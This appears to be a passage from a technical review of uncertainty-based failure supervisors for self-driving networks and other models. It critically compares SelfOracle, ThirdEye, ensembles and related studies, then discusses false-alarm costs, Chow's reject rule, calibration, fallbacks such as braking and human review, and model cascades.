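| Score | Caught, 5% target | Precision | Nominal false alarms | Caught, 1% target | Precision | Nominal false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 28% | 4.6% | 56% | 32% | 0.2% |
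| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 30% | 5.2% | 60% | 34% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 56% | 30% | 4.5% | 11% | 24% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 19% | 2.2% | 0% | no alarms | 0% |
| Recurrent network | 10% | 32% | 0% | 4% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 12% | 5.4% | 21% | 11% | 4.0% |

The introduction of the 2019 preprint pairs the 77% of failures caught with a false-alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions, but the results do not support this. The supervisor that caught 77% of failures raised false alarms in 4.6% of nominal windows. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, that supervisor caught 56% of failures.

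With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 11.9% of safe windows in altered conditions, compared with 4.6% in sunshine. In altered conditions, it raised about five false alarms for every two correct ones. Precision also depended on how often the car failed. Chauffeur had the fewest failures, and the autoencoder caught 81% of them, the largest share for any driving model. Its precision on Chauffeur was only 20%, however, compared with 33% on DAVE-2 and 32% on Epoch.

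The recurrent network had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, which measures performance over all thresholds, so a developer who compared only the areas would have chosen it. But at the 5% target it caught only a tenth of the failures, because the fitted threshold was far too high for its scores.

SelfOracle's ranking of windows hardly got worse when the reaction period grew to about 6 seconds. Stocco and Calzana did not expect this and suspect the tracks are the reason, since weather that builds up smoothly leaves signs of trouble long before a failure. Because worsening weather makes images less familiar and also makes the car more likely to fail, it is hard to tell how much SelfOracle's predictions depend on the driving itself. A simple rain or light sensor with a threshold might also have predicted many of these failures, but the experiment didn't include one.

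### Attention maps

SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it cannot directly detect that the driving network is badly trained. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) aims to fix this with attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. To make a map, the software calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the angle. It repeats this on 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results. The influential pixels lie mostly along the lane edges when the car is driving well, but more of them can lie in the background shortly before a failure.

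ThirdEye can turn each map into a score by taking its average value, its average change since the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from sunny driving. Using the highest score in each short window gave the best results.

Stocco and colleagues tested these scores on DAVE-2 in the same simulator. Their 349 failures came from 51 laps in bad weather or altered light and 20 sunny laps driven by mutants, which are copies of DAVE-2 deliberately trained with faults such as wrong labels. The mutants caused about two thirds of the failures, or more than 11 per lap. Although they are unfit for real roads, their laps test whether a supervisor can predict failures when the weather is the same as in training.

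With a 5% target, ThirdEye's score based on changes between maps caught 99% of all failures with a precision of 44%, while SelfOracle caught 86% with a precision of 31%. The difference was largest on the mutants, where ThirdEye caught all failures three seconds in advance and SelfOracle caught 54%. One mutant drove straight on at a right-hand bend, and SelfOracle's error passed the threshold only once the car was off the road and the view had changed.

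The reported overall advantage may be too large. Stocco and colleagues combine precision P and recall R, the share of failures caught, into one figure that gives recall more weight:

F₃ = 10 · P · R / (9 · P + R)

ThirdEye's reported F₃ is 49% higher than SelfOracle's. In the most extreme weather, however, SelfOracle's reported F₃ is 33%, while its reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F₃ of 68%. Averaging over several weather conditions might explain the gap, but ThirdEye's figures show no such gap. If SelfOracle's F₃ there is 68% instead of 33%, ThirdEye's overall lead shrinks to about a quarter.

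### Ensembles and dropout

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used the variance of several predicted steering angles as the uncertainty score. They trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 and built ensembles of 2 to 120 networks from them. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout with seven dropout rates and between 2 and 128 runs per image. The test data were 265 failures from the ThirdEye recordings.

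A supervisor counted as catching a failure if it raised an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds before the failure. This is easier than SelfOracle's original test, which required more than 4 seconds of warning. The table averages results over extreme weather, moderate weather and mutants, and precision is also averaged over the three warning times. The confidence level is one minus the target false-alarm rate.

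| Supervisor | Confidence level | Precision | Caught 1 s ahead | Caught 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 99.9% | 78% | 100% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 99.9% | 79% | 100% | 88% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 99.9% | 96% | 100% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 99% | 37% | 98% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 99% | 60% | 94% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
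| ThirdEye | 95% | 24% | 93% | 82% | about 105 times the ensembles' |

An ensemble of five networks caught about as many failures as an ensemble of 50, in a seventh of the time. With 128 runs, dropout took 46.9 ms per image and caught slightly fewer failures on average than with 32. The attention maps were by far the slowest method on this computer, although the ThirdEye paper had argued that uncertainty methods generally required too much computation for live use.

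The ranking of SelfOracle and ThirdEye also reversed. In 2022, ThirdEye had the higher F₃, at 85% to SelfOracle's 57%. In 2024, SelfOracle was ahead by 75% to 66%, although the failures came from the same collection of recordings. Grewal and colleagues matched the length of the windows to each recording's actual frame rate, which they say changed the results for both older methods. They also tested SelfOracle at stricter thresholds than the 2022 study did. If choices like these can reverse a ranking, small differences between supervisors in such experiments are weak evidence that one is better.

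### Which confidence level, and which false alarms?

Grewal and colleagues tried five confidence levels between 95% and 99.999% for each method, and the table shows the one with the highest F₃ on the test failures. A developer could not choose the level this way before deployment. The choice of configuration adds to the problem, since the three dropout versions they report are the best of 63 and the three ensembles are the best of 30, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one version.

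This makes all the results look somewhat better than they should, but it probably doesn't explain why the ensembles performed best. They did well at all five levels, so a developer could have picked any level blindly and still had a good ensemble. Dropout got worse above 99%.

The way the study counted false alarms is a bigger problem. Grewal and colleagues write that false positives come from nominal simulations, which means one sunny lap for each of the three groups of failures. Elsewhere they say they measured precision in anomalous conditions. The ThirdEye paper contains the same claims. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless precision combines correct alarms from the altered drives with false alarms from the sunny laps.

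If false alarms were counted only in sunny conditions, a precision of 100% means only that the supervisor raised no alarms on a sunny lap. A supervisor that raised an alarm in every second of bad weather and never in sunshine would catch every weather failure with perfect precision, but the car could never drive in the rain. SelfOracle's original figure of 28% took false alarms in bad weather into account, so it cannot be compared with the ensembles' 96%.

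Counting this way also makes precision depend on how many failures the researchers collected. If one sunny lap produces 10 false alarms, precision is 50% with 10 caught failures and 91% with 100. In the ThirdEye study, precision was roughly twice as high on the mutants, which had the most failures, as on either weather group. One would expect this if the false alarms came from similar sunny laps each time.

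The ensemble scores may also not reflect the uncertainty of the network that was driving. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks and ran them on existing recordings, so the networks in the ensemble had not been driving when the failures happened. On the mutant laps, sound networks scored images from a car that a faulty network was steering. They may have disagreed because the car was already in an odd position on the road. This would still be a useful warning, but it would not show that the faulty network was uncertain.

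### Tests on a small rover

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies with a physical vehicle, a small rover that follows a track of coloured tape indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second. The supervisor it proposes makes a small change to each camera image and checks whether the steering changes as it should. The most successful version on the rover mirrors the image. If the network steers 10 degrees to the right on the original, it should steer 10 degrees to the left on the mirror image. If it steers only 4 degrees to the left, the score is 6. Computing this score takes one extra run of the driving network.

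Ayerdi and colleagues made the rover leave its track in three ways. They put digital filters such as fog and noise on its images, changed its surroundings (for example by covering the tape or shining a torch), or gave it a faulty network. They also tested the supervisors on failures from the ThirdEye recordings. All thresholds were 10% above the highest score on a few normal laps. These are the shares of failures caught, with two figures where the rover drove on two circuits:

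| Supervisor | Rover, image filters | Rover, changed surroundings | Rover, faulty network | Simulator, weather and light | Simulator, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 35% / 65% | 44% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 43% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31% / 37% | 11% / 11% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 33% | 17% | 46% |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 9% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |

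SelfOracle was the best of these in the simulator but nearly useless on the rover. Even in the simulator, it raised false alarms on 17% of the normal recordings. The test data may explain much of the difference between the simulator and the rover. The normal simulator recordings were the same images that the autoencoder had trained on, so its error on them was low. The rover drove on circuits that were not in the training data, so even a normal lap may have looked unfamiliar. On the first circuit, the AUROC for telling filtered drives from normal ones was only 0.26, so no threshold would have made SelfOracle useful there. The original SelfOracle experiment also trained and tested on the same three tracks.

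The ensemble's results are harder to explain. Ten networks caught 26% of the weather and light failures and 22% of the mutant failures, while Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of ten caught over 90% of failures in both extreme and moderate weather and on the mutants. One difference is that Ayerdi and colleagues built the ensemble for each faulty network from ten copies with the same fault, which is closer to real use. They also smoothed the scores over ten frames, whereas Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in each second. Their threshold was stricter too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble's AUROC on the mutant failures was 0.42, a little worse than guessing. Grewal and colleagues' 2024 result may therefore not hold for ensembles in general.

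The rover is slow, the circuits were indoors, and changed surroundings account for only 18 of the recorded failures. In these results, an alarm at any point in a rover recording counted as correct, with no minimum warning time. Still, a method that did well in the simulator failed on the rover, which is a good reason to test on full-size cars before relying on any of these figures.

### SelfOracle as a baseline

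More recent work uses SelfOracle mainly as a baseline. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) brings the idea back from live supervision to testing, predicting near misses in order to generate better tests. Its tool, Foresee, takes a drive that ended safely in CARLA, a simulator with city streets and traffic. It predicts the paths of the car and of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and looks for moments when they almost collided. It then cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each such moment and reruns it with a small change, such as a different model of car in the other lane.

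The baseline used SelfOracle, retrained on CARLA images, to choose which moments to rerun. With the two driving systems tested, InterFuser and Transfuser, Foresee found 122 collisions on average, SelfOracle 88 and random choice 53. SelfOracle found twice as many as random choice with InterFuser, but only 13% more with Transfuser. An unfamiliar image therefore does say something about risk, though less than the movements of the other road users. (Foresee reads those movements from the simulator's records. A car on the road would have to estimate them.)

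*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, July 2026) trains a small network on simulated drives that include crashes, rather than on normal driving alone. Each frame gets the label 1 if a collision follows within three seconds, and 0 otherwise. The driving system is Apollo, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu, which has separate modules for perceiving objects, predicting their movement, planning a path and controlling the car. EvoEye's monitor reads the messages from all four modules over the last five frames and outputs a risk between 0 and 1, which takes 2.5 ms on an ordinary processor.

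Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye in the CARLA simulator with cars cutting in on a motorway and at an intersection where the car must cross other traffic without a protecting signal. One baseline was an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle but fed with Apollo's messages instead of images. EvoEye's monitor separated dangerous frames from safe ones much better than this baseline, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.58 on the motorway and 0.92 against 0.71 at the intersection.

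It still raises many false alarms. The reported precision and recall imply the following counts for whole test drives, when a single frame above the threshold is enough for an alarm:

| Monitor and target false-alarm rate per frame | Motorway: collisions caught | Motorway: safe drives with an alarm | Intersection: collisions caught | Intersection: safe drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
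| EvoEye, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| EvoEye, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| Autoencoder, 5% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
| Autoencoder, 1% | 13 of 25 | 43 of 50 | 50 of 99 | 13 of 33 |

A target of 5% per frame led to an alarm in most safe drives, even though the drives lasted only about 22 seconds on the motorway and 11 at the intersection. Precision on the motorway was 37%, but a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 33%, because a third of the drives ended in a collision. The 1% setting at the intersection looks more practical, though it missed over a third of the collisions.

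The typical warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the motorway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. Frames more than three seconds before a collision are labelled "safe", so at least half of the first alarms on the motorway were false by the study's own labels. Some may have had nothing to do with the coming collision.

The monitor described so far learned from six hours of randomly chosen drives in each kind of traffic. EvoEye then runs for six more hours, choosing new drives similar to those where the monitor's predictions were worst, and retrains the monitor on the results. At the 5% target, this raised the share of dangerous frames caught from 49% to 56% on the motorway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. On drives with frames the first version had missed, the retrained monitor did better than one given the same amount of extra random driving.

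EvoEye predicts failures better than SelfOracle in these tests, but SelfOracle was designed to detect unexpected conditions. Stocco and Calzana trained it only on normal driving because such conditions are by definition unknown during training. Its autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly, which gives it a way to detect them. EvoEye was trained and tested on drives from the same two kinds of traffic, with the same ranges of speeds and positions, so whether it would recognize a different kind of danger is an open question.

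### Acting on the alarm

The alarms did not change what the car did in any of these experiments. The researchers ran the supervisors on recorded drives or used them to choose new tests, and the SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensemble papers all leave the fallback to future work. The results therefore show how many failures came after an alarm, but not how many a fallback would have prevented.

The ThirdEye and ensemble studies treat a three-second warning as enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, citing earlier work in the Udacity simulator. On a dry road, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about two seconds. On packed snow, it might manage only 2 metres per second squared and need almost seven seconds. A three-second warning would then give the car time to slow down but not to stop, in the kind of weather that causes many of the failures.

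A fallback also changes the supervisor's later inputs. If the car slows down in fog, the driving network may avoid the failure, but the image stays foggy and the score may stay high, so the car would need a rule for when to resume normal driving. Hard braking could also cause a collision, which the Udacity lane-keeping tests could not reveal because there was no traffic behind the car. A simulator would make it fairly easy to run the missing experiment, which is to repeat each drive many times with the fallback on and many times with it off, and compare the number of failures.

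These studies also tested a narrow range of driving systems. Most used small networks that turn one camera image into a steering angle, and none used a vision-language-action model like the one that controlled the robot arm in the ReAP experiments. A driving model of that kind may plan several seconds ahead, so a supervisor could score the planned path as well as the current image. But the model would also be much larger, and running five or ten copies for every camera frame would take far longer than the 2.5 ms that an ensemble of DAVE-2 networks needs.

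## False alarms, fallbacks and their costs

An alarm is worth raising only if the fallback does less harm than the error would have done. The false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to judge this, because a seemingly low rate may still mean a false alarm every minute, and every fallback has its own dangers.

### Alarms per hour

SelfOracle's looser setting raised false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows in sunny conditions. An hour contains 1,200 such windows, so this setting would raise about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter setting, at 0.2%, would raise about 2.4.

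How many alarms are real depends on how often the car would fail. Suppose one window in 100,000 comes just before a failure, which means about one failure in 83 hours of driving. Per 100,000 windows, the two settings then give:

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of failures caught | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms | 4,600 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 0.77 | 0.56 |
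| Real alarms | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 360 |

With the looser setting, someone who drives an hour a day would sit through about 4,600 false alarms in the twelve weeks between failures.

In general, let π be the share of windows that precede a failure, r the share of failures caught, and f the false-alarm rate in all other windows. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In this example, with 77% of failures caught, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.77 in 100,000 windows, or one false alarm every 108 hours, for half the alarms to be real. Researchers would need several hundred hours of ordinary driving to check such a rate, but SelfOracle's tests in sunny conditions covered 18 laps.

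The calculation makes strong assumptions. The failure rate is invented, and if failures were ten times rarer, only about one alarm in 60,000 would be real. The share of failures caught comes from simulated bad weather and may not carry over to other failures. The calculation also applies the false-alarm rate from sunny conditions to the whole trip, but in altered light and weather the rate was 11.9%, or about 143 alarms an hour. It counts each flagged window as a separate alarm, though a driver might experience several in a row as one long interruption.

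Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured false alarms per hour. Their system uses microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden around the corner at blind junctions. With target false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 5% per window, it raised 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. At the 1% rate, back-to-back three-second windows would give only 12 an hour. The actual count was probably higher because the software makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

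These figures come from only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of recordings without a hazard, so a single alarm adds 9.7 to the hourly rate. The three rates correspond to about 6, 11 and 27 alarms, and the 95% interval for the middle rate runs from 19 to 214 an hour. The system is also not an uncertainty supervisor, and the car was standing still. Xu and Sankar built on an earlier sound classifier that, on a moving car, detected 97% of hidden vehicles but raised about 1,660 false alarms an hour.

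### Chow's rule

Low precision does not by itself make a supervisor useless, because a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. A rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 compares the two costs. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, C_e the cost of acting on a wrong output, and C_r the cost of rejecting an output, whether right or wrong. Accepting costs p·C_e on average, and rejecting costs C_r. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

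p > C_r / C_e

If a rejection costs 1 and an error costs 1,000, the system should reject any output with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Accepting an output with a 0.5% chance of error costs 5 on average, while rejecting it costs 1, so rejecting such outputs is worthwhile even though, on average, 199 of every 200 rejections would be false alarms.

With the same costs, the looser SelfOracle setting does more harm than good. Per 100,000 windows, its alarms cost about 4,600 and prevent failures that would cost 770, even if the fallback always works. The stricter setting's alarms cost about 200 and prevent failures that would cost 560. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one adds 4,400 alarms and catches 0.21 more failures, so it is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 21,000 times as bad as an alarm. That ratio might be reasonable if a failure is a fatal crash and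 an alarm causes a brief slowdown. It is harder to defend if each alarm triggers emergency braking, which can also injure people.

The threshold should also change with the situation. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold as the stakes rise. In a car park, misreading a sign might be as bad as 50 rejections instead of 1,000, so the threshold would be 2% instead of 0.1%.

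*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that when all errors are equally serious, the right score for Chow's rule is the probability of error, not entropy. Two outputs with the same largest softmax value imply the same chance of error, so the rule treats them alike even when their entropies differ.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

Chow's rule uses the value of p, the estimated probability of error, and not just the order of the scores. The probabilities therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that outputs assigned a 1% chance of error are wrong 1% of the time. Suppose rejecting an output costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs 1,000, so that the rule rejects outputs when p is above 0.1%. If a network assigns a 0.05% chance of error to outputs that are wrong 1% of the time, the system accepts them at an average cost of 10 each, when rejecting them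 would have cost 1.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) measured this cost for models that choose among options written in ordinary language. The models picked which of five requests a person was making to a voice assistant, and the system either accepted the choice or passed it to a human reviewer. When an error costs as much as ten reviews, Chow's rule accepts choices with more than 90% confidence. With this rule, on requests in Portuguese, the commercial model Jev, which was fairly well calibrated, cost the equivalent of 0.25 reviews per request. The open-weight model Laya cost 0.99, almost as much as sending every request to a person, which would have cost 1.

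Brom then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by one fitted number, and Laya's cost fell to 0.79. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, its cost was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, both higher than the cost of reviewing every request.

Even a good model's scores may not be reliable enough for the 0.1% threshold. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gave 728 of the Portuguese answers a probability of 1.00. Four of these (0.55%) were wrong. If one error were as bad as 1,000 reviews, accepting one of these answers would on average be as bad as 5.5 reviews, so Chow's rule would send all 728 to a person. The lower end of the 95% interval for the error rate is 0.15%, still above the threshold.

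Testing such a strict threshold takes a lot of labelled data. By Brom's formula, developers need at least 298 accepted test cases with no errors to have 95% credibility that accepted answers are at least 99% accurate. For 99.9% accuracy, they need at least 2,994. The result may not hold in new conditions. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests to ensure 95% accuracy among accepted answers, but that threshold reliably did so in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

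Surprise scores and reconstruction errors are not probabilities, so developers have to convert them first. Xu and Sankar converted their sound-based score with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. This reduced the average gap between stated and observed risk from 0.167 to 0.034. For a driving supervisor, the labelled data would need enough failures to estimate very small probabilities, which is difficult if a failure happens once in 83 hours.

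Chow's rule as stated also assumes that the fallback always works. If the fallback fails with probability q and that failure costs as much as the original error, rejecting costs C_r + q·C_e. The system should then reject only when

p − q > C_r / C_e

With costs of 1 and 1,000 and a fallback that fails 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 5.1%.

### Comparing fallbacks

What a rejection costs depends on the fallback. Besides stopping a car or passing an image to a person, a system can ask the user for more information, as Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, suggest. The main options differ most in how much time they need:

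| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | Time it needs | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A sudden stop | About 2 seconds from 30 mph on a dry road, nearly 7 on packed snow | A collision from behind |
| Slowing gently to a stop | Delay for passengers and other traffic | Nearly 7 seconds from 30 mph at 2 metres per second squared | A slow or stationary car in moving traffic |
| Handover to a driver | The driver's attention | Several seconds, or more if the driver is looking away | A late or wrong reaction, or a driver who ignores alarms |
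| Human review | An expert's time | Minutes to days | A backlog, or mistakes by an overloaded reviewer |
| A larger remote model | One extra call | Often under a second, if the connection works | A lost connection, or a confident error by the larger model |

### Emergency braking

Official records on automatic emergency braking give some idea of what false alarms can do on real roads. These systems brake when their sensors seem to have found an obstacle, not when a network's output is uncertain, but unneeded braking is dangerous whatever triggers it.

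In May 2023, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 that allegedly braked for no reason. Its summary lists 347 reports, including 24 crashes or fires and 13 incidents with injuries. It also lists one fatal incident but zero deaths. In 2026, Hyundai recalled certain Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because software in the front camera could apply the brakes unexpectedly. Consumer Reports (2026) lists 376 reports, four injuries and four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind.

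Complaints about Teslas concerned braking while driver-assistance features were in use, which NHTSA treats separately from emergency braking. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by mid-February 2022, when it opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports and a closing date of 29 June 2026. Basenor, a car accessories seller, says in its blog post *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026) that the agency found no pattern of collision risk.

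These counts can't be turned into alarms per hour, because they don't include the hours driven and many drivers probably never report a harmless event. They also don't show whether the systems do more harm than good, because they leave out the collisions the systems prevented.

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) went further than the driving experiments in the previous section by making the car brake when the alarm came. They used a simulated one-tenth-scale car in crossing traffic. Its controller plans a path 20 times a second by solving an optimization problem, with constraints that keep the car away from each obstacle. The alarm measures how hard those constraints are to satisfy. It rises when the car is running out of ways to escape, so it is not an uncertainty score either.

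Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking at the start could have prevented. The new alarm came in time in 213 of them, compared with 146 for a set of 15 detectors based on distance, speed and time to collision. In 85 cases, only the new alarm came in time. Chahine and colleagues re-ran these 85 with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided the collision in 82.

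That result is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm counted as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the calculated last moment at which braking could avoid the collision. Braking at such an alarm should therefore nearly always work, and the re-run mostly confirms the calculation.

The experiment also has no control condition, as Chahine and colleagues acknowledge. A control would re-run the scenarios with the same braking at moments when there was no alarm. If that avoided most of the collisions too, perhaps because a car that stops early never reaches the crossing, the alarm would account for little of the benefit. They also did not re-run the harmless scenarios in which the alarm went off, so the experiment can't show how many collisions needless braking would cause. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and would not have reacted to a car that stopped in front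 of them.

### Slowing down and handing over

Slowing gently does less harm than emergency braking when the alarm is false, but it requires an earlier alarm. In a separate set of simulated merges, Chahine and colleagues had the car give way when the alarm came. It gave way safely but ended up no further from the other vehicles than before. When they made it accelerate instead, it left the road.

To take over, a driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand the situation and act. Frequent false alarms make a successful takeover less likely. Xu and Sankar write that people ignore a warning that comes too often, which is known as alarm fatigue, but they did not test this on drivers. At 55 false alarms an hour, drivers would probably stop responding to every one.

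Developers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for confirmation, but this uses up some of the time left to act. One example comes from a system that was not an uncertainty supervisor, the automated driving system in the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system's developers had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, because they were concerned about false alarms.

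The delay began whenever avoiding a collision would have taken harder or more abrupt braking than the system's limits allowed. For one second the system held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator in the driver's seat took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. The NTSB's timeline shows how little time was left:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
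|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
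| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The operator looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. If she had taken about as long to respond this time, she would have been too late even if the alert had sounded without delay, so a human fallback had little chance.

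IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that braking hard at that point could still have lessened the impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and about 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. By a rough estimate from these speeds, it would have hit her at about 18 mph if the brakes had immediately reached the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the estimated impact speed is still more than 30 mph.

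Besides the delay, the system had failed for over four seconds to identify what it was detecting, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. Uber later changed that design and also made the system keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

### Human review

Expert review suits tasks that can wait, and its main drawback is the time it takes the expert. In the invented traffic-sign example from the first section, a person would need about two reviews to catch each error with the weaker network and about 13 with the better one. The better network reduced the total number of reviews, but each review was less likely to catch an error.

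Medical screening has the same problem because most images are normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in Germany who read hundreds of mammograms a week, most with no sign of cancer. Two radiologists read each one, and the programmes are short of staff. Norway's programme also uses double reading, which *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes as a growing strain on radiology services.

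Dividing the work between networks and doctors can save a lot of this time. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways to do this in liver-cancer screening. In the most successful one, radiologists checked the images in which one network detected no lesion and those that another network classified as not needing a recall. This cut their workload by 54.5%, or 2,192 of 4,021 images. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was not meaningfully worse than with the original procedure, and false positives fell.

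The study supports sharing work between networks and radiologists, but it isn't evidence for uncertainty scores, because the networks' answers determined which images the radiologists saw. The radiologists mainly checked images the networks had classified as negative, where a mistake could mean a missed cancer. An uncertainty supervisor would instead send them the images with uncertain answers and accept confident negatives without review, including any that were wrong. The study was also a simulation, so it can't show whether radiologists read less carefully when software has already given an answer.

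### A larger remote model

In Weiss and Tonella's two-supervisor design, introduced in the first section, one supervisor monitors a small network on the user's device and another monitors the large remote model that handles the hard inputs. The remote model gets the full input, but the small network can use a reduced version. If the second supervisor also rejects the remote model's output, the system raises an exception or runs a final fallback.

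Weiss and Tonella give the example of a wildlife camera that takes a picture every 15 seconds. The small network handles pictures with no animal in them. In fog, it mistakes a deer for a beaver, but with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to the remote model, which recognizes the deer. If mud covers the lens, both models have low confidence, and the park staff get a warning.

In a film-review test, the small network was right 79% of the time and the remote model, a version of GPT-3, about 90%. The combination of the two matched the remote model's accuracy while sending it only 55% of the reviews. On answerable questions about Wikipedia passages, the combination gave exact answers 72.2% of the time, against 69.5% for the remote model alone, while sending on 59% of the questions. The combination can beat the remote model when the small network gets some inputs right that the remote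 model gets wrong.

The combination was also faster on average than the remote model alone. The small network took 0.05 seconds per film review and the remote model 0.32 seconds. With 55% of reviews sent to the remote model, the combination averaged 0.23 seconds. But a review that needed both models took about 0.37 seconds, longer than the remote model alone would have taken. This delay hardly matters for film reviews, but a car at 30 mph travels about 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, and it may not have a connection.

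The second supervisor can't correct errors that the first one accepts. Weiss and Tonella added unanswerable questions to the Wikipedia test, so that for 63% of the inputs, neither model could answer correctly. With a false-alarm target of 10% and about half the questions sent to the remote model, 34% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 39% for the small network with its own supervisor. The combination accepted more answers, 81% against 65%. Weiss and Tonella suspect that tightening the second threshold removed correct remote answers while wrong local ones still got through. They tested the design mostly on familiar data, so it is unclear how well it works in unusual conditions.

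An ambiguous input may be no easier for the larger model, in which case sending it on uses an extra call without improving the result. Weiss and Tonella suggest sending on only inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, but this is difficult in practice, as the failed attempts to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty show.

In a cascade of language models, a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is low. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others.

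Bouchard proves a formula that helps explain this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. Let A₁ be the AUROC with which the cheap model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ the AUROC with which the same confidence separates the expensive model's right and wrong answers. The gain in accuracy over sending on queries at random, averaged over all possible shares of queries sent on, is

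a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the expensive one is right 90% of the time, and A₁ is 0.85. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to the expensive model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 7.4 points. If the same queries are hard for both models and A₂ is also 0.85, the gain falls to 4.2 points. The score detects the cheap model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second case it sends on more queries that the expensive model also gets wrong.

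Poor calibration can also reduce the benefit. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used cascades to grade educational assessments. Compared with always using the large model, they cut costs by 76% for Claude models, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini. The Gemini cascade agreed slightly less well with the reference grades than the large model alone, which the study attributes to the small model's poorly calibrated confidence. The thresholds came from the same data as the results, so the savings may be somewhat overstated. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) notes that no formula turns a target error rate into a confidence threshold, and sets its deferral rule with conformal prediction instead.

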